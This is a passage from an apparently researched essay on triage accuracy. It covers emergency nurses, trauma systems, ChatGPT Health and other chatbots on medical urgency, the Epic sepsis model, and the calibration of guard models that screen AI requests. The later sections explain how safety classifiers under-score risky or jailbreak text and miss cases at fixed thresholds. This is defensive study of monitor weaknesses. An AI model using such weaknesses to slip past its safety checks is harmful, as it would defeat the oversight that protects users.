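Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, used these records to check how nurses triaged 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. The nurses used the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level I (most urgent) to level V that more than 70% of US emergency departments use. The researchers later determined the correct level from the treatment each patient received. Patients belonged at level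 I if they needed a lifesaving intervention, such as a breathing tube, within an hour of arrival, and at level II or higher if they needed one later in the visit.

By this standard, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of visits and under-triaged only 3.3%. But they under-triaged 60.9% of the roughly 28,400 patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within the hour. These patients made up about 0.5% of visits, so under-triaging all of them would have raised the overall rate only from 3.3% to 3.5%.

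Most of the patients in the 60.9% were at level II and would still have been near the front of the queue. The 14.1% whom nurses placed at level III or lower, alongside most of the waiting room, are more worrying. Examples of such errors included placing patients in septic shock at level III and placing stroke patients at level IV when they needed clot-dissolving drugs. The standard also relies on hindsight. A patient can be stable at the triage desk and collapse 40 minutes later, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate a bad rating from an unexpected decline.

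Some of the errors look avoidable. Many under-triaged patients at level III later needed concentrated sugar solution for low blood sugar, and more than half of them were taking insulin or another drug that can cause it. Their prescriptions were already on file, so an automatic warning might have helped the nurse. Under-triage rates also varied threefold between hospitals, and Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than white patients after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

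### What trauma care accepts

Ambulance crews and hospitals must quickly decide whether an injured person needs a specialist trauma team. The American College of Surgeons recommends that they under-triage no more than 5% of cases, and it accepts many false alarms, or over-triage, to reach that target. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* gives the acceptable over-triage rate as up to 35%, while *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* gives it as up to 50%. The difference probably reflects a change in the recommendation, since *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* reports that the College lowered its range for over-triage from 30–50% to 25–35% in 2014.

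Few services meet these targets. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme*, a study of a Korean trauma centre, cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9% and over-triage from 19% to 79%. According to the Taipei study, no inclusive trauma system keeps under-triage within the guidelines and over-triage at an acceptable level. The study also mentions a looser Dutch limit of 10%, which these systems also fail to meet.

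The study of alarm criteria shows why the targets are hard to meet together. At the Swiss trauma centre in the study, staff under-triaged 20% of severe injuries, and the over-triage rate was 76%. If they had applied the published criteria strictly, under-triage would have fallen to 4.6%, but over-triage would have risen to about 87%.

Changing individual criteria can be more efficient than making the whole system stricter or looser, but a single target of 5% doesn't show which criteria to change. Dropping one rule about people injured in cars and trucks would have avoided 257 false alarms and added 8 missed patients, or about 32 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. Calling the team only for patients with a much lower level of consciousness would have avoided 28 false alarms and added 9 missed patients, or about 3 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a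 false alarm, the hospital should drop the vehicle rule and keep the consciousness rule as it is.

### The ChatGPT Health test

When a chatbot triages patients, a mistaken urgency rating can reach the patient without a nurse seeing it first. On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that, among other things, suggests how urgently someone should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

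The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios from 21 fields in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on how serious the problem was, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as poor insurance. Combining these details in every possible way gave 16 variants of each version and 960 responses in total.

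ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four urgency levels for each case. Three physicians had independently rated the cases using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. They considered only one level correct for half of the 60 versions, and the results below are for that half.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
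| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% |

ChatGPT Health was right in 66% of these responses. It did best in the middle of the scale and worst at the two ends. When it over-triaged people who could have stayed at home, the error was mostly mild. It usually suggested booking an appointment, and it sent none of them to the emergency department. Its under-triage of emergencies was more serious, because it advised patients who needed hospital care immediately to see a doctor within a day or two.

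The 51.6% figure comes from only two medical problems, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma responses but only 5 of the 32 for ketoacidosis. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and it under-triaged none of those 128 responses. Counting all 192 responses together would lower the under-triage rate to 17%.

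Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, since both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The asthma result is still strong evidence of a specific fault, because the same dangerous advice appeared in nearly every variant. A person with those symptoms would probably have received it.

For the other half of the versions, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Only 3 of those 480 responses fell below the acceptable range. But when both the emergency department and an appointment within 24–48 hours were acceptable, ChatGPT Health recommended the appointment 72.7% of the time. A system that followed the trauma services' priorities would have favoured the emergency department.

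Race and sex had no significant effect on under-triage, though the test was too small to rule one out. The rate was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, but the data are compatible with a rate from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients. Obstacles to getting care also had no significant effect.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health is unlikely to do better with real users, who leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. That is plausible, but the test format may also have made the service look worse. ChatGPT Health had to choose a single triage level after one message, whereas in an ordinary conversation it could ask a follow-up question, or tell someone with asthma to go to hospital if the inhaler stops working. The researchers also used a single prompt template, and they tested the service over only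 three days, so the results may not apply to later versions.

### Averages and the gravest cases

The nurses and ChatGPT Health both did worse in emergencies than they did overall. This is partly because emergencies are at the top of the triage scale, so every wrong rating of one is under-triage, while patients who belong at the bottom can't be under-triaged. Adding mild cases to a test therefore lowers the overall under-triage rate even if the system gets no better at recognising emergencies.

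A larger test on breathing problems shows the effect in newer models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (July 2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 patient questions to three chatbots, which could answer in their own words. A third of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The table gives the under-triage rates, with the last column calculated from the other two.

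| Model | All 150 questions | 50 high-risk questions | Other 100 questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 9% |

All three models under-triaged high-risk questions more than twice as often as other questions. Emergencies are rarer in real use, so the overall rate would reflect these failures even less. If only 1% of questions were high-risk, ChatGPT-5.5's overall under-triage rate would be about 3%, although it would still under-triage 8% of the emergencies. The 8% is based on only 4 of 50 answers, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

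The pattern mostly disappeared in a test of urological emergencies that August. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, gave six models 50 cases in Chinese, three times each. Half of the cases needed emergency care, and four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the emergency every time. These four still had overall under-triage rates between 2.7% and 4.7%, but only because they told some people who needed a routine appointment to stay at home. The overall rates therefore made their handling of emergencies look worse than it was.

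Cai and colleagues suggest that the task may have been easier than ordinary emergency triage. The cases came from one specialty and gave fairly complete information, and the models only had to choose between the emergency department, a routine appointment and home. Conditions such as a twisted testicle also have striking symptoms. The four models caught every emergency while sending at most 4% of the other cases to the emergency department, so they did not succeed by sending everyone there.

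Repeating each question revealed failures that a single attempt could have missed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right advice in 93.3% of its answers to emergencies, but for 3 of the 25 emergencies it gave the wrong advice at least once in three tries. When Xiao and colleagues asked each question twice, ChatGPT-5.5 contradicted itself on 1 of the 150 questions, Gemini on 3 and Grok on 5. Consistent answers can still be unsafe, as with ChatGPT Health's answers about the asthma attack, which were highly consistent but usually wrong.

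Some answers recommended the right level of care but were still unsafe. In one urology case, Kimi 3.0 and DeepSeek V4 correctly recommended emergency care for a painful swelling that was cutting off blood flow, but also gave detailed instructions for treating it by hand at home, which could have delayed proper treatment. Across all six models, 3.1% of answers contained an error the urologists considered dangerous. In a routed system, the receiving model could make the same kind of mistake even after the classifier correctly flagged the request.

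The largest study of chatbots uses real patients, but it is harder to interpret. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the recorded details of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital and compared the models' ratings with those of the doctors on duty. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. DeepSeek scored highest, at 0.467, and GPT-5 Instant lowest, at 0.176.

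On average, each of the seven models rated patients as slightly more urgent than the doctors did, but GPT-5 Instant predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom doctors admitted to hospital. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at choosing a department, did well with eye problems and children but poorly with the shock room, which takes the most severe cases. It scored 0.87 for ophthalmology and 0.19 for the shock room on a measure that combines how many of each department's patients it found with how many of its choices were right.

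These results fit the idea that averages hide serious failures, but they don't test it directly, because the study gives no under-triage rate for each level of urgency. The comparison also treats the Greek doctors' ratings as correct, so a model that agreed with them perfectly would have repeated any mistakes they made. The Californian records show that experienced staff can often be wrong about the sickest patients. The models were at a disadvantage because they had only the written record and couldn't see whether a patient looked pale or confused.

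### Unusual presentations

Emergencies may also be missed because the patient doesn't have the symptoms people expect. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients with one of three life-threatening conditions at the same 21 Californian hospitals. Nurses under-triaged 36.7% of them.

| Condition | Patients | Reported the expected symptom | Rated level III |
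|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Major heart attack | 4,534 | 79% (chest pain) | 16% |
| Tear in the aorta | 480 | 48% (chest pain) | 30% |
| Bleeding around the brain | 915 | 46% (headache) | 39% |

Across the three conditions, nurses assigned a middling priority more often when fewer patients reported the expected symptom. This suggests a link, but three conditions are too few to establish it, and heart attacks are also far more common than the other two. A better test would compare patients with the same condition who did and did not have the expected symptom.

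Under-triage delayed some treatment. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta waited a median of about 48 minutes for an order for protective drugs, compared with 31 minutes for those nurses had rated correctly. They also spent about an hour longer in the emergency department before transfer or admission. The delay could matter because earlier studies estimate that some aortic tears kill another 0.5% to 2% of patients every hour, but the researchers did not measure deaths. Under-triage delayed orders for scans for bleeding around the brain by only 2.4 minutes, which may have made no difference.

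Heart attack patients waited no longer when nurses under-triaged them. All the hospitals had a protocol for giving patients with possible heart attacks a rapid electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Half of these patients had one ordered within five minutes, whatever their rating. Like the parallel checks described earlier, the protocol can catch what triage missed. Sax and colleagues point out that no such quick, universal test exists for the other two conditions. Treating every patient who might have one of them as urgent would overwhelm the department.

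The chatbot studies contain similar failures. ChatGPT Health recognised the textbook emergencies but missed an asthma attack, though asthma is common. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief, and his carbon dioxide level was starting to rise. ChatGPT Health correctly described this as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but based its advice on his current condition instead of where the attack was heading. It noted that he was "still speaking in full sentences" and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

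Cai and colleagues describe a similar mistake by Claude Opus 4.8. A 58-year-old man with diabetes had numbness and swelling near the genitals and a low fever. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue and needs urgent surgery. Claude attributed the numbness partly to nerve damage from diabetes and recommended an ordinary clinic visit "today or tomorrow". It advised going to the emergency department only if the fever passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or the pain became substantial. The urologists thought the advice relied too much on fever and pain, which may be mild at first.

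Together, these cases are a good reason to test a system on emergencies that don't look like emergencies yet, but they don't show how often current models miss them. The urology test deliberately included atypical cases, and four of the six models still caught every emergency.

### Reassuring details and the crisis banner

Reassuring information can also lower a rating. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by adding remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" to half of the variants. In cases with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health changed its usual rating in 3.3% of responses without a remark and 13.3% with one. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a remark raised the odds of a change nearly twelvefold, with a wide margin of error.

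The practical effect was smaller than this suggests. Of the 32 ratings that changed after a remark, 30 were still medically acceptable. Some remarks were falsely alarming rather than reassuring. Of all 40 changed ratings, with and without a remark, only 21 moved towards less urgent care. In cases with one correct triage level, the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage. The experiment shows that a friend's opinion can change a borderline rating, but it gives only weak evidence that reassurance makes ChatGPT Health miss clear emergencies.

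Normal test results had a larger and often useful effect, reducing over-triage of patients who could stay at home from 95.3% to 34.4%. For a sore throat, for example, ChatGPT Health usually recommended a doctor's appointment when given only the symptoms, but never when also given a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count.

Test results did not reduce under-triage in emergencies. The rate was 46.9% without them and 56.2% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But all five ketoacidosis errors came from the version with blood results. In one of those answers, ChatGPT Health said that the patient's potassium and creatinine were fine for now, "which is reassuring", although other results in the same message showed ketoacidosis.

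The clearest example involved ChatGPT Health's "Help is available" banner, which links to a crisis line. In one scenario, a 27-year-old seeking help mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only the symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results, even though blood tests don't measure suicide risk.

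The written advice was more reliable than the banner. In both versions, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the physicians had judged acceptable. Without the banner, a reader would still have learned that the problem needed prompt attention, but would not have seen the link to immediate help.

The researchers then tested more suicide scenarios, bringing the total to seven in two versions each. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions, and never in the 160 responses to the other ten. It appeared for only one of the six versions in which the patient had a method of suicide in mind, compared with three of the eight others, a pattern Ramaswamy and colleagues consider "paradoxically inverted". With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that the banner was usually missing and that irrelevant information could turn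 it off completely.

The researchers could not examine the software that triggers the banner, so the cause is unknown. One possible cause is that the software gives a single score to the whole message, so a sentence about pills counts for less when a long list of normal blood test results surrounds it. ChatGPT's distress routing might have the same weakness if it works in a similar way. But the researchers recorded only the banner, so the study doesn't show whether the blood tests also affected which model answered.

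Later models may be less easily misled by reassurance. Cai and colleagues put misleading cues into some of their urology cases, including patients who played down their symptoms and relatives who suggested the wrong explanation. They do not report results for those cases separately, but if any of the 25 emergencies contained such cues, four of the six models were not misled by them.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

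Most of the chatbot evidence comes from written cases, in which nobody can be harmed. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four studies that followed real patients using automated triage in ordinary medical practices. All four tested tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees, not large language models. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies defined the term differently.

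| Country | Compared with | What counted as under-triage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Finland | A nurse's rating | Any less urgent rating | 17.2% (151 of 877) |
| Canada | A physician's rating | A missed urgent case that could lead to harm | 2% (9 of 581) |
| United States | Visits to an emergency department within 48 hours | A visitor whom the tool had not rated as an emergency | 12.5% (2 of 16) |
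| Netherlands | A nurse's advice by telephone | Advice not to call a doctor when the nurse advised calling | 11% (14 of 126) |

The definitions may explain most of the gap between Finland and Canada. The Finnish researchers considered most of the 151 under-triaged cases harmless, and judged only 21 of the tool's ratings, or 2.4%, to be unsafe. That is close to the Canadian figure of 2%, which also leaves out errors unlikely to cause harm.

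The rates also have different denominators. The American rate is the share of emergency department visitors whom the tool missed, while the Canadian rate divides the misses by everyone in the study, including people with minor complaints. The choice of denominator also explains the gap between 3.3% and 60.9% in the Californian study. Similarly, a front classifier's misses per million requests could look tiny even if it caught only half of the risky ones.

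Judging a tool's accuracy by what patients did next can also be misleading. In the American study, 53% of the people whom the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them probably had no emergency, but others may have ignored good advice or gone somewhere else for care. Comparing the tool with a nurse's rating avoids this problem, but the nurse can also be wrong.

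Small samples add further uncertainty. The Canadian tool caught all 10 emergencies in its study, but a tool that misses a quarter of emergencies would still catch 10 in a row about 6% of the time. When Alamoudi and colleagues combined three of the studies, they estimated an under-triage rate of 5%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 92%. Recalculating the rates with the same dividing line between seeing a professional and self-care narrowed the interval to 0.8%–32.6%, which is still too wide to be of much use.

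None of the four studies attributed any serious harm to the tool, but Alamoudi and colleagues' table marks harmful events as "not assessed" in all four. The best evidence of safety comes from two smaller checks. The Finnish researchers reviewed their 21 most worrying cases and found no patient whose safety had suffered, and none of the 14 under-triaged Dutch cases involved life-threatening symptoms. But no study followed its patients for long, so a delayed cancer diagnosis, for example, would have gone unnoticed. Even a study that followed 1,303 patients closely and found no serious harm could not rule out a rate of about 1 in 430.

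None of the studies compared triage accuracy between patient groups, so they also cannot show whether the tools were less safe for some groups than others, although three recorded patients' age and sex, and one also recorded race. Meanwhile, use of these systems is growing. England's health service announced a national rollout of AI triage through its app in 2026, before anyone had published a study of its safety in real patients.

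## When risk scores do not match real risk

A front classifier has to rank risky requests above harmless ones. Its scores also have to be calibrated, which is a separate requirement. Developers usually measure ranking with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen risky request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

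The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all, as in the earlier example, leaves it unchanged. A classifier that scored every risky request 0.9% and every harmless one 0.1% would have an AUC of 1, but with a 1% threshold it would never escalate anything.

### A calibration error in numbers

In a more realistic case, a classifier sorts 100,000 requests into three groups:

| Score | Requests | Risky requests | True risk | Escalated at a 1% threshold |
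|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.0125% | 90,000 | 45 | 0.05% | No |
| 0.5% | 9,000 | 180 | 2% | No |
| 5% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | Yes |

The scores rank the groups correctly, but each score is a quarter of the true risk. The middle group has a true risk of 2%, so the system should escalate all of its requests, but it escalates none. It therefore misses 225 of the 425 risky requests, compared with 45 if the scores were correct. A developer who knew about the error could fix it without retraining, either by multiplying every score by four or by lowering the threshold to 0.25%.

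The usual measure of such errors is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort cases into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, giving bins with more cases more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |oₘ − sₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, N is the total, oₘ is the share of the bin that proved risky, and sₘ is the bin's average score. For the three groups above, the ECE is 0.90 × 0.0375 + 0.09 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 15, or about 0.32 percentage points.

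Researchers typically consider an ECE above 10% poor. This one is far lower because the 90,000 requests in the bottom group dominate the average, and their scores can't be far wrong when almost none of them are risky. A useless classifier that scored every request 0 would have an ECE of only 0.425%, and one that gave every request the base rate of 0.425% would have an ECE of zero. Neither would ever escalate a request. When risky requests are rare, the gap in the bins near the threshold is more informative than the overall ECE.

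### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, built a model that calculates a sepsis score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019.

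The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the study, summarised the results in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospital stays, or 7%, and the model missed 1,709 of them, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. It still sent alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Staff had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the sepsis cases it caught.

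Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.77 to 0.83 that Epic reported. The Michigan researchers also found poor calibration, but recalibrating the scores would not have fixed how the model ranked patients by risk. Part of the gap came from a disagreement over how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

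Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. It outperformed the first version at every site, but sites needed different score thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. The table gives the threshold each site needed to catch 60%.

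| Health system | Threshold | AUC | Correct among flagged patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases. Staff would also have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

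In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy of the second version on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. They warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The model's AUC was 0.89 and its ECE was 0.05. Because only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis, scoring every patient 0 would have given a lower ECE, 0.029, without identifying anyone.

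Another test, reported in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), used the version of Epic's sepsis model that hospitals get before local tuning. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation. If that score meant a 25% risk, at least a quarter of the flagged patients should have developed sepsis, but only 14.5% did. The AUC was 0.86 when measured with one high score per hospital stay, but 0.62 when measured with predictions throughout the stay. By the second method, staff would get about 24 false alerts for every true one.

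Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version of the model, while 95 used the better second version.

### Calibration tests of guard models

A guard model is a language model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Studies of guard models usually calculate expected calibration error (ECE) from the model's confidence in its verdict. By this measure, if a guard model is well calibrated, the verdicts it gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

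Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. Most guards were overconfident, and several gave over half their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Results also varied greatly between datasets. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on another.

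Newer models have similar problems. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. The guard models were better calibrated on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma 50.2%.

Hu's results also show that a model can have a good overall ECE and still be dangerous. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, at 12.7%, yet it missed 54% of harmful items. Its ECE was 6% on harmless items and 31% on harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem, with an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless items.

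The model that ranks texts best by risk may not make the best decisions at a fixed threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that hides parts of a text and compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" help it predict the missing words. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the largest Qwen3Guard model ranked texts better than the new guard, scoring 89.8 against 84.5 on a measure similar to AUC. But at a threshold of 50%, the new guard had a higher F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (77.6 against 68.9). Across the paper's tests, the new guard also had a lower average expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.8% compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard.

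Hu recorded two confidence scores from each model: the probability it assigned to its verdict and the number it gave when asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The reported number was better calibrated for all six general-purpose models, but the internal probability was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Why scores become inaccurate

Risk scores often fail to match real risk because the share of risky requests in the training data differs from the share in real traffic. Suppose half the training examples were risky but only 1 in 1,000 real requests is. If risky and harmless requests otherwise resemble those in the training data, dividing the odds implied by a score by 999 gives the real odds. A score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then corresponds to a real risk of about 0.9%. Guard tests often use balanced sets like Hu's, so a classifier that is well calibrated on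 such a test would greatly overestimate risk in ordinary traffic.

Changes in users can cause the opposite error. If a service attracts more people who misuse it and risky requests become four times as common, a request that the classifier correctly scored at 0.5% last month now has a risk of about 2%, but the classifier still scores it at 0.5%. This matches the middle group in the earlier example.

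Changing the model that writes the answers can also worsen the calibration of a classifier that checks them. Liu and colleagues tested guards on responses to jailbreak prompts and found that Llama-Guard2's expected calibration error (ECE) was 5.8% when a Qwen model wrote the responses and 39.4% when Zephyr did. Developers who add a model to a router therefore need to recheck the output classifier's calibration.

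An unfamiliar writing style can sharply lower a classifier's risk scores while barely changing how it ranks cases. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a Polish safety classifier mostly on statements and then tested it on commands, such as "Write how…". On the commands, its AUC for self-harm, which measures ranking, was still 0.94. But true self-harm cases scored only 0.27 on average, compared with 0.81 on familiar text. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would miss many cases that it ranked near the top. The test contained only 31 self-harm cases, but scores for sexual content and crime fell just as steeply.

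*Guarding the Meaning* found that guards' scores shifted when researchers paraphrased a response without changing its meaning, especially in smaller models. Hu's items were all in English, so they can't show how scores change across languages.

Attacks produce text unlike ordinary traffic. When Liu and colleagues tested WildGuard on jailbreak prompts, it had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. That F1 means at least 86% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence could account for at most 14 points of the ECE. If both figures come from the same verdicts, most of the ECE must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence. Such a guard works well at a threshold of 50% but may fail at a higher one.

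In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually "because the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and said it was adjusting the thresholds. The statement concerns blocking rather than routing, and OpenAI published no figures. Lower thresholds would work well if the classifier underestimated all harmful content by a similar amount, but if it underestimated only some kinds, lowering the threshold for everything would add false alarms on the rest.

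Retuning a classifier can damage its calibration without making its verdicts less accurate. *UniGuard* (2026) trained a small guard with a penalty for scores that were too high or too low. Based on its published averages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 8% with the penalty and 30% without it, while F1 was about 69% in both cases. Retuning does not always harm calibration, since the guard's average ECE on its original tasks changed by only 0.04 points. But a developer who checked only F1 after an update could miss a large change in the risk scores.

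The instructions can also affect which errors a model makes. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", two of the four models tested switched between mostly false alarms and mostly misses on some datasets.

### Differences between groups

A classifier can be well calibrated overall and miscalibrated for every group of users. Suppose 90% of the requests that the classifier scores at 0.8% risk are in English, with a true risk of 0.6%, and 10% are in Polish, with a true risk of 2.6%. Together their true risk is 0.8%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) for these requests is zero. With a 1% threshold, the system never escalates these Polish requests, although it should escalate all of them.

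The sepsis model had very different error rates by age. At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found:

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Correct among flagged patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 0.8% | 22.9% |
| 34–69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 32.2% | 13.7% |

Lower sensitivity in younger patients doesn't prove miscalibration, because even accurate scores would put fewer patients above the threshold in a group where sepsis is rare. The last column suggests miscalibration more strongly, because alerts were more likely to be right for young patients than for old ones. The model may therefore have scored young patients too low relative to older ones, but the figure for the youngest group comes from only about 80 alerts.

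Comparing AUCs would not settle the question, because a group's AUC would stay the same even if the model gave everyone in that group a quarter of their true risk. Wong et al. and Dutta et al. both made this kind of comparison, measuring how well the second version ranked patients within different groups.

### Recalibration

The simplest fix is to correct the classifier's scores without changing the classifier itself. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a constant T, which pulls overconfident scores towards 50%. With T = 2.7, for example, a score of 99% becomes 85%. Hu's general-purpose models needed values of T from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction cut their ECE to between about a third and a sixth of what it had been.

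Temperature scaling changed none of Hu's verdicts, because scores above 50% stay above 50%, but it could change many for a router with a threshold of 1%. The same T = 2.7 turns a score of 0.5% into 12%, so the router would escalate requests it had treated as safe. That would help only if their true risk were above 1%. Temperature scaling also can't correct for risky requests being rarer in real traffic than in training, since that requires lowering every score. Platt scaling can, because it adds a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them.

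Both methods need recent, labelled examples that resemble the traffic. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's T on one small dataset and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average ECE for prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's for responses worsened from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried estimating each guard's bias from a blank input, which needs no labelled data. This slightly improved the average for five of the six guards that classified prompts, but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%.

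The Polish study shows two ways recalibration can go wrong. When Górski and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to familiar text, the average F1 across categories on the unfamiliar commands rose only from 0.18 to 0.22. Choosing thresholds on the commands themselves gave 0.60, but this used the test labels and so overstates what a developer could achieve.

Recalibrating on new data caused a different problem, because 97% of the new commands involved crime and almost none were safe. After the team recalibrated a later version of the classifier on some of these commands, it flagged every safe text as crime. Recalibrating on a mixture that included safe text cut false alarms to 5.5%, but average F1 on the commands fell from 0.70 to 0.50. A developer who recalibrates only on known attacks or user complaints could also end up with a classifier that flags safe text as risky.

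Checking whether a low risk score is accurate also takes many requests. Among 200 requests scored at 0.5%, an average of one will be risky if the score is accurate, and four if the true risk is 2%. Actual counts vary by chance, so the two rates can easily be hard to distinguish. With 2,000 requests, the expected counts are 10 and 40, and the rates are much easier to tell apart.

### Separate thresholds and uncertain cases

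A developer can also set a different threshold for each language, subject or group of users. The four health systems needed separate thresholds for the sepsis model, and a separate threshold for Polish would fix the problem in the example above. But each group needs enough confirmed cases to set its threshold, and Tuttle and colleagues had only 54 sepsis cases among patients under 34. The system also has to identify the group correctly, and a user's age is harder to identify than the language of a message.

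The developer must also decide whether thresholds should equalise the true risk at which the system escalates or the share of risky requests it catches in each group. If a 1% risk justifies escalation, the system should escalate at a true risk of 1% in every group, even if it then catches a smaller share of risky requests in some groups than in others. Setting thresholds to catch the same share in every group would mean escalating on weaker evidence in some of them.

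A third repair sends uncertain cases to the more careful branch. Hu tested a version of this by assuming that people would review the half of the items each model was least confident about. Gemma-2-9B's error rate was 8.4% on the remaining half, compared with 17.3% on all items. OLMo-2-7B's was still 24.7% on the remaining half, because many of its mistakes were among its more confident verdicts. Recalibrating with temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence.

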